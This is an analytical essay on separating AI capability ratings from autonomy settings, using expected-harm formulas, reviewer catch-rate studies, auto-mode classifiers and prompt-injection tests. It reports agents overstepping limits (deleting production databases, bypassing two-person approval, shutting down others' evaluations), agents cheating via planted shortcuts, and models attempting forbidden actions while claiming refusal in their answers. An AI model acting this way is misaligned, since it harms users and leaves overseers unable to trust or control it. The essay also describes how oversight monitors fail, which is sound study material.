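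Older results also show a narrower spread for stronger models. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on a coding benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than any of these models, and its ARC-AGI-3 scores still differed enormously between harnesses. Perhaps the harness matters less when the tasks are easy for the model, however strong it is.

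Evaluators can't apply a standard correction, either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently different harnesses rank the same models. Reliability was 0.85 on a benchmark that tests reproducing research results but only 0.15 on one that tests using websites, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

Propensities may depend less on the harness. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents would cheat by taking optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 50.9% of runs in its own harness and 58.0% in a shared one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 71.1% and 67.0%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The result covers only one kind of misbehavior in two models, but it gives some support to studying propensities separately.

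### Measuring capability before deployment

The principle of rating potential rather than deployment suggests that an evaluator can measure capability before anyone decides how to use a system. This is harder if the score depends on the harness. Using only a minimal harness would keep most deployment choices out of the rating, but an evaluator who did so might have given GPT-6 Astra 17.5% on games the model could play almost perfectly. Such an underestimate could be dangerous in a safety test.

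Testing with the best harness anyone has found comes closer to measuring potential. But someone, possibly the model itself, may later build a better one, so the rating is only a lower limit. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models wrote harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revised them twice. Across 27 attempts, scores ranged from zero to almost perfect, and a good harness did not guarantee an equally good revision. A harness that a model builds for itself seems to be part of the model's capability, much as a person deserves some credit for a calculator she has built.

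*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several harnesses when judging the model, and treating the harness as part of the system when judging a deployed system. An evaluator also has to divide up the harness to keep the capability and autonomy ratings separate. She can fix the tools, memory and automatic error checks first and list them with the capability score. She can then run the test in a sealed environment with the approval rules switched off, and the company can choose those rules afterward. If the bank gave its agent a new memory system, the agent would need a new capability test, whereas a new approval rule would change only the autonomy rating.

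This division fails when a single part of the arrangement does both jobs. If an engineer at the bank reviews every release, her review limits the agent's autonomy and also catches its bugs. The agent and the engineer together might release working code 98% of the time, when the agent alone would manage 85%. Only the 85% measures the agent itself, but customers experience the 98%, which would fall if the bank dropped the review.

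## The argument that the split makes risk clearer

The bank's customers care how often faulty code reaches them, which depends on both the agent and the engineer who reviews its releases. Morris and colleagues make a general claim of this kind. They say that considering capability together with the way people interact with a system will allow more nuanced risk assessments than considering capability alone. They don't set out the steps, but the argument seems to go like this:

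1. A system does harm only through some route to the world.
2. The autonomy setting changes how many of the system's actions pass along that route and how many of them someone checks.
3. Someone can choose the setting.
4. The chosen setting describes the oversight that really happens.
5. Therefore, capability alone misstates risk, and capability and autonomy together describe it better.

The argument concludes only that separate ratings for capability and autonomy make risk clearer than a single rating does. A few cases where autonomy makes no difference wouldn't refute this, because an assessor who has both ratings can ignore one of them. It would be a stronger objection if the autonomy rating were often wrong, since people who wrongly believe that somebody is checking an agent may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

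### Routes to the world

The first premise is hard to dispute if "route" is defined broadly enough. A model on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads can't hurt anyone, however capable it is. Safety researchers call the tools, accounts, data and permissions through which a system can affect the world its "affordances". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes sandboxing, which limits the ways an agent can directly influence the world, as a protection against autonomous behavior, but notes that it isn't always possible when an agent's job is to act in the world.

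A system with little capability can still do serious damage when it acts without human approval. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that switched some old code back on. The software placed orders automatically, and the firm lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before its staff stopped it. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) use the case to argue that harm often comes from errors that run unchecked rather than from inaccurate models. The old code would have ranked near the bottom of a capability scale, but it did so much damage because it was connected directly to the market and ran for so long before staff stopped it.

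People also choose autonomy settings without knowing all the ways an agent could cause harm. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In one, a coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to destroy production data. Whoever let the agent work alone probably thought the risk was much smaller.

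### The effect of review in numbers

A simple formula shows why the second premise matters. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s.

N is the number of actions the system proposes, and p is the share of them that would be harmful if carried out. The catch rate, c, is the share of harmful proposed actions that a human or automated reviewer stops. The severity, s, is the average harm done by a harmful action that gets through.

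Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 0.5% of them, or five, are harmful. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions lets one through on average, and a reviewer who catches 10% lets 4.5 through. With no review, all five pass. The model's capability rating is the same in all three cases because the model is the same. Its autonomy rating differs only when there is no review, since a user approves the agent's actions in the other two cases. Yet the agent with the careless reviewer is nearly as dangerous as the agent with none.

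Srivastava and Sah's published formula has a similar structure:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

The expected loss from a decision is the probability that the system fails (F), times the probability that a failure leads to harm (H) at automation level A, times the expected severity (S) of that harm. The second probability corresponds to 1 − c. The formula assumes that the automation level doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this can be false, for example if companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly, or if those systems handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases.

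Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital. Assuming that the firm could have lost at most $500 million, they calculate that faster shutdown and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, while better testing would have cut it to $45 million. These figures illustrate the formula but are poor evidence about trading firms, because Srivastava and Sah assume that 15% of failures would get past the better oversight and infer a 98% chance of failure from a single loss.

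Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, splits the problem the same way. The harms it considers can happen only if the model attempts something harmful and succeeds. Anthropic estimates the chance of an attempt from evidence about the model's behavior, and the chance of success from evidence about monitoring and security. It considers serious harm very unlikely from models that can't do complex technical work reliably and whose work people review heavily, and more likely from models that routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Both capability and oversight differ between these examples, so they don't show how much each contributes to the risk.

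### When the model improves

A more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p in the formula, so risk need not rise with the capability level. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to reduce some risks of the lower levels, such as incorrect execution of tasks. But a more capable system may do more damage when it goes wrong, which would raise s, and its mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower c. The table continues the invented example, again with 1,000 actions.

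| Model | Harmful share, p | Severity, s | Catch rate, c | Expected harm with review | Expected harm without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | $1,000 | 80% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| More careful | 0.1% | $1,000 | 80% | $200 | $1,000 |
| More careful, able to do more damage | 0.1% | $20,000 | 80% | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| The same, with mistakes that are harder to spot | 0.1% | $20,000 | 40% | $12,000 | $20,000 |

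The more careful model without review does no more expected harm than the original model with review. An assessor who looked only at autonomy would rank these two arrangements wrongly, and one who looked only at capability would miss the fivefold difference that review makes to the original model's expected harm.

Dropping review adds N × p × c × s to the expected harm. That comes to $4,000 for the original model, $800 for the more careful one, and $16,000 for the one that can do more damage. The harm that a given autonomy level adds therefore depends on the model's capability. This supports the claim that assessors need both ratings, and it means they can't score each rating for danger and add up the scores.

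Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview is a real example of this. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released, but still judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, and people used it more autonomously. As quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because the novice is unlikely to take anyone up the hardest mountains.

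An incident in the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* shows how a model's access affects the severity of its mistakes. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful about this. The same mistake could have done much less damage if the model had had access only to that researcher's work.

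The value of p also does not reliably fall from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, a later model, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on tests of alignment. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer may therefore have to raise its estimate of risk because it has become less sure of p, even if the autonomy settings stay the same.

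### Harm without autonomy

A chatbot can do severe harm just by writing to its user. Wang and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who formed an intense attachment to a companion chatbot over ten months and died by suicide. His family's lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fueled the attachment. In another case, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there.

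The first premise still holds in these cases, because the harm came about through the user. The second premise fails, because no autonomy setting would have made much difference. Both users saw everything the chatbot wrote, which counts as close human involvement on any of the scales. An approval prompt would only have let the boy choose whether to receive the next message, and in such cases the harmful output affects the judgment of the person who would have to catch it.

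Of the 695 incidents, Wang and colleagues coded 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a person took part in every contribution the system made, and 242 as high. All 12 of their failure types appeared in both groups, though 49 of the 54 cases of unhealthy dependence were low autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn that the counts depend on what journalists and others reported, so they can't be used to determine whether failures are more common at low or high autonomy. The incidents do show that serious harm can occur even when autonomy is low.

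"Levels of AGI" partly allows for this, since it lists radicalization and targeted manipulation as risks of AI used as a consultant. But the danger comes mainly from how persuasive the system is and how vulnerable its user is, so an assessor would learn more from a persuasion test than from the autonomy level.

Deliberate misuse also needs little autonomy. Someone who wants to make a weapon can ask a model for advice and do everything else himself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that assessing AI's danger means considering autonomy, access, persistence and safeguards as well as capability, but it stresses that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Morris and colleagues similarly expect risks below Expert AGI to come more from human actions.

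Approval steps don't stop such a user, because he will approve. In the formula, c falls to zero however many times the system asks for approval, unless somebody else is also checking. The autonomy setting doesn't protect anyone from the user, though it does protect the user from the agent's mistakes and may protect other people from them too.

The same problem arises in safety tests of Feng and colleagues' agent, which needs one approval to earn money. An evaluator who ran it without a user would see it fail and might rate it safer than it is. A single approval may also let the agent take its next 1,000 actions freely, in which case the reviewer has checked a plan at most and will catch none of the mistakes made later.

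To judge the risk of dangerous advice and misuse, an assessor mostly needs to know what the model can do and who can use it. The autonomy rating adds little information, and a low one could make the risk seem smaller than it is.

### Whether the setting describes the oversight

The third premise is usually true of developers, because they decide which actions the software will block, but it is less true of users. Wang and colleagues found that users could mostly either hand over a task or shut the system off, with few controls in between. For example, when a design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, its maker, Figma, disabled the whole feature.

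Users may also think they have set an agent's autonomy level when they have only given it an instruction. A company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a freeze, and it deleted his production database anyway. He had typed the restriction as an ordinary instruction, so nothing enforced it.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and got around a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Anyone who read the company's rules would have concluded that two people were checking such changes. In another incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had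 deleted more than 200.

Human oversight can also weaken even when the controls work perfectly. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months died when his car drove under a tractor-trailer. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip, and his hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. He hardly acted as the supervisor the design required. Wang and colleagues accounted for this problem by coding each incident according to the role people actually held at the moment of failure. A regulator who relied on a developer's description of its product could mistake the intended role for the actual one.

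Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. An approver has to follow a long plan, anticipate side effects and judge each step as an expert would, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. She gets tired and starts approving without much thought. Over time, she also does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses the skills she needs to notice mistakes.

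Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its model on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the training rewards the model for producing them. The next reviewer would then have even less information for spotting errors, and the catch rate would fall although the setting never changed. They present this as a risk rather than an observed result, and some of their evidence about fatigue comes from developers' own accounts of their work.

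An organization can test the fourth premise by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many its reviewers catch, or by checking whether reviewers still spend longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Researchers have also measured catch rates in experiments. Knowing the catch rate of the bank's engineer would help much more in judging risk than knowing that the engineer is an "approver".

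Another remedy is to include real oversight in the definition of the level. Srivastava and Sah score a system from 0 to 1 on how far it decides for itself, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. The automation level is the highest of the three scores. A system that needs approval scores 0.5 for decisions, but if its failures go unnoticed for weeks, it might score 0.9 for detection, making its level 0.9. The drawback is that improving the approval process wouldn't lower the level unless people also detected failures sooner.

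Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, review agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They define each level by the tools an agent can use to read information, the tools it can use to change things, and the checks it can't bypass. They found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change configurations or run without a person, where companies most need to know that the checks work.

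### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which Mitchell wrote in 2025 with three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, draws a much firmer conclusion. It argues that risk to people increases as agents are given more control, and that developers should never build agents at the top of the scale.

The paper's scale has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses how to use tools, and at the fourth, it decides whether to keep going. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and her coauthors collected claims about agents from products, industry surveys and news reports, drew up a list of 14 values, and asked how greater autonomy affected each one.

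They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Problems of accuracy, consistency and truthfulness begin in the underlying model, so they exist at every level of autonomy, but they get worse as one error leads to another. Autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks for assistiveness, efficiency and relevance. An agent that does more for its user may save her time, for example, or leave her with many errors to fix.

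People accept many risks for the sake of benefits, so rising risk alone wouldn't justify a ban. The case for one is that at the top level of autonomy, developers lose control over the code an agent can run. At lower levels, they can use that control to block an agent from contacting third parties, for example. A top-level agent writes and runs its own code, so it could create a process that gets around such a limit. The paper finds many foreseeable harms from giving up all control and no clear benefit, so it recommends semi-autonomous systems.

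The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. This is good evidence for keeping a human check on an unreliable system that could start a war. But the people checking had independent sources and strong reasons to concentrate. Someone approving an agent's 300th request of the day, with only the agent's own summary to go on, is much less able to catch a mistake.

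Under the formula, risk rises each time people give up some control, provided that N, p and s stay the same and reviewers stop some harmful actions without adding mistakes of their own. This may not hold when the systems differ, as with the careful unsupervised model in the table, or when reviewers do harm, as in the very complex work for which Feng and colleagues make an exception. In their other exception, closed environments, s is close to zero.

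Some supporters of full autonomy also think that strong AI could compensate for human error and irrationality, or that AGI would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The 2025 paper replies briefly that if anyone builds AGI, people should still keep some control over it. This seems right about most of the promised benefits, since a system can design better batteries while people retain the power to stop it. The reply is less convincing for work in which a person can't react quickly enough to help.

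Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of "fully autonomous". In the 2025 paper, the term means systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion about systems that can develop their own objectives and have no responsible human oversight. At Feng and colleagues' top level, the user has only an off switch. Suppose a user plans all of a coding agent's work and decides when it writes and runs each program. The agent would be at the top of the first paper's table because it writes and runs new code, but it is at Level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is the operator. The words "beyond predefined constraints" would probably exempt it from the ban, but then the ban depends more on the constraints than on the level.

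Mitchell and Ghosh's 2026 paper with Passi also complicates the 2025 recommendation. If overseeing agents wears people down, a semi-autonomous system may lose much of its safety advantage. They would still keep oversight, but propose that reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks, keep practicing the work without AI, and sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's. They answer the objection that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that nobody has demonstrated alignment that good, and that training on the approvals of worn-out reviewers could make matters worse.

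*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a more permissive view. It accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and asks for human decisions at points chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Agents that prove reliable would then need fewer approvals. This policy makes sense if reliability means a low p and s stays the same. But if an agent is given more freedom and then more important work, s rises, and its record on small jobs is weak evidence of how it will handle the new work.

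### What the two ratings sort well and what they hide

The two ratings work best for mistakes that an agent makes with its own tools and that a person could stop in time. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking. The mistake required both the capability to complete a purchase and a setting that let the agent do so. Similarly, a misaligned agent inside a company needs both the skill and the freedom to do damage.

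The ratings are less informative when an action is hard to undo. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when harm is irreversible, reviewing an agent's actions and undoing harm afterward can't replace removing the agent's means of doing the harm. A reviewer with a 99% catch rate still misses one harmful action in a hundred. That rate is excellent for misfiled invoices, but it may be unacceptable when the agent could delete a bank's only copy of its customer records. The bank would do better to remove the agent's ability to delete them.

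An average also hides how errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the share of actions, a, that an agent should take without review. If reviewing an action costs r, an unreviewed action does expected harm h when errors don't spread, and β measures how strongly they do spread, the cheapest share is

a = (r − h) / (2βh),

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. In the book's examples, when h is about a third of the cost of review, the agent should take 78% of its actions unreviewed. When h is 80% of that cost, the share drops to 8%, and when h exceeds it, the share is zero. These figures come from a conceptual model rather than data, and the formula treats a reviewed action as harmless. With a catch rate of 10%, paying for review would make sense much less often, and the company would have to find another way to make the agent safe.

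Attackers are a further problem because they can change p, which isn't a fixed property of a model. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. An agent that almost never exports records by accident might do so nearly every time for someone who has found the right wording. Neither a capability level nor an autonomy level records who can send the agent instructions.

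Autonomy scales based on the user's role also leave out everyone except the user. One agent in Wang and colleagues' collection was exploring a booking system and removed a stranger from a waiting list to see what it could do. Its user asked it to undo this, but it couldn't restore the stranger's place. The stranger had never dealt with the agent and had no way to object. A label for the user's role would have been the same whether or not the agent could access other people's bookings.

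*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore proposes setting an autonomy limit for each action instead of for a whole system. The limit depends on how bad a mistake would be, how easily someone could reverse the action, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether anything independent of the model can verify it, and whether an adversary could influence it. By these criteria, the bank might let its agent edit a test file without asking, since the bank can restore the old version in seconds. The bank would set a much lower autonomy level for changes to the program that checks the agent's work.

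## What happens when the same model runs under different settings

The bank's limits on its agent protect the bank only if whoever reviews the riskier actions notices the bad ones. The catch rates in the expected-harm formula came from an invented example, but researchers have since measured real ones. They have also tested how the same model behaves as a chatbot, as an agent with tools, and as a member of a team.

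### A human check and an automatic check

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each command that the settings don't already allow. In "auto mode", a classifier (a second AI model) reviews these commands instead. It is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving commands.

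Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared human and automatic checks on an agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

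Adding human review of every command to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming the reviewers behaved as these testers did. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who approves commands is an approver, at Level 4, while one who leaves approvals to auto mode is closer to an observer, at Level 5, so the agent has more autonomy in auto mode. Yet the testers let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as auto mode did. Having a human approve commands can therefore be less safe than having fewer human checks. An autonomy level describes who can stop an action but not how often they do, so an assessor has to measure that separately, for example by planting dangerous commands, as the researchers did here.

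In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, but the figure alone can't establish that, because if 99% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew the planted command was dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans more critically. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and someone may reject one because she wants a different feature, not because she has noticed a danger. Approval rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on how developers authorize the work of coding agents, cites a system whose engineers approved 82% of its plans. It also cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust.

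### Limits of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic paid for the experiment and sells the product. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Someone who sees a dangerous command in a test environment may reasonably assume it's harmless, whereas an engineer whose own database was at risk would probably read it more carefully.

The automatic check may also do worse on less obvious cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what its user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Some of the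 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission, so people had caught at least those.

A check could reach a perfect catch rate by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter too. The version in the earlier post blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Despite this low rate, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably" a step backward for people who carefully review every action. In the August announcement, Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auto mode beats someone clicking through prompts, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with an attentive engineer who reviews a few important actions.

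Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, there was a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Manually approved sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

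This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned sessions to the two modes at random, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. Different flagging rates could also distort the result, and the announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. For example, if the pipeline flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the published rates would mean about 6 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 7 in auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

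Some sessions labeled "manual" may have included commands that no person saw. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### The same model under attack

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a web page or file that an agent may read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how often such attacks succeeded against Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic did not see them beforehand. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

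| Model and product | Attacks that succeeded without review | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Adding automatic review to the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduced successful attacks by more than two-thirds. But the Claude models without review resisted attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with it. Ranking these four arrangements by autonomy alone would put them in the wrong order, as it would with the careful unsupervised model in the earlier hypothetical example.

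Anthropic commissioned and published this test, so independent replication would be valuable. The test also used a shared browser connection, which left out the safeguards each company builds into its own. OpenAI has since released a new version of its automatic review, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

A classifier's miss rate can also change while the setting keeps its name. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but users would have seen the same "auto mode" label before and after.

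### How well people supervise agents

Independent studies also find that supervisors miss a lot, though not always as much as Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, were not. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones.

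In another group, a model let eight of the necessary actions through and sent the rest to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones. These users blocked 53.9% of the unnecessary actions. This suggests that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. It doesn't test whether a model can block harmful actions, because the model only chose which actions people saw.

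The last group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions the assistant asked about. Some of this group joined later without random assignment, so the comparison isn't perfect. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, which is a reason not to measure oversight by asking people whether they feel in charge.

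Yan's participants probably caught more than Anthropic's testers partly because their task was easier. They read plain descriptions of actions, more than a third of which were unnecessary, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies also counted different things, and a participant who refused a lounge pass in Yan's study may only have wanted to save $25.

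Reviewing finished work has similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect, and participants knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the error in 28 of these 71 tasks. When they missed it and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

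The time participants spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the hidden error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Participants had seen the results of their earlier work by then, which may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement.

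A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Right after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors. After one correct task in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a catch rate measured just after an incident could overstate how many errors people usually catch.

Clearer displays don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how a web-browsing agent reports its work, adding a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who wrongly accepted an answer often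 said the agent's process was reasonable. A developer who measured only speed or confidence would have thought that oversight had improved.

Human supervision helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms or misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which protected them but left the work unfinished. They also focused on the agent's actions and noticed less of the rest of the page.

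Outside experiments, people decide how closely to watch an agent. For the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), this depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several didn't always read the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. Watching less closely can be sensible for unimportant work, but it means that the same approval setting can provide much less protection when the user is short of time.

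Prompts can also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine but doesn't show the commands inside the script, so even an attentive user would have difficulty catching a mistake.

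### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Settings can affect what a model attempts as well as how many of its mistakes a reviewer catches. In 2024, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* reported that models which refused harmful requests as chatbots often carried them out as browser agents. An agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors, and one built on o1-preview pursued 63. People had reworded the requests for these runs, so the new wording may also have affected the results.

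Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave models the same requests as chatbots and as agents, changing only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the access to a computer. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 4% of a set of common harmful requests as a chatbot and 21% as an agent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 10% to 44%.

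The kind of access also mattered. On a separate set of harmful computer tasks, GPT-5 completed 42% when it could type commands into a terminal, but 21% when it had to use a mouse and a graphical interface. Agents using the graphical interface often opened the wrong program and got stuck, so the lower rate isn't evidence that GPT-5 was more cautious there. Some of this accidental protection will disappear as agents get better at using graphical interfaces.

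More recent tests directly measure how models use their tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for work in areas such as finance, law and education, and asked them to do things that the rules forbade. They varied only the end of the system prompt. One version reminded the model to check that actions were authorized, and another encouraged it to use its tools. The table gives the share of runs in which the model did not attempt a forbidden action.

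| Model | No addition | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences from the developer could therefore change GPT-5.2's rate by 57 percentage points, although its permissions stayed the same. But a high rate doesn't always reflect good judgment. With no addition to the prompt, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. When models did use a tool, only 11% to 24% of runs were free of forbidden actions, and Claude was no longer far ahead. Similarly, DeepSeek's strange improvement when told to use its tools came mostly from using them less.

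A model's written answer can also give the wrong impression of what it did. In 219 of the runs with a safety reminder, the model attempted the forbidden action and then refused the request in its final answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have counted these runs as safe.

Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the oversight. In some runs nothing monitored the tools, in others software silently recorded violations, and in others it blocked them. The models attempted forbidden actions about equally often in all three conditions, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about ten points. Blocking reduced how often private information appeared in the models' answers, by 6 to 31 points with the unaltered prompt. In the expected-harm formula, blocking raised the catch rate without noticeably changing how often the models tried to do harm.

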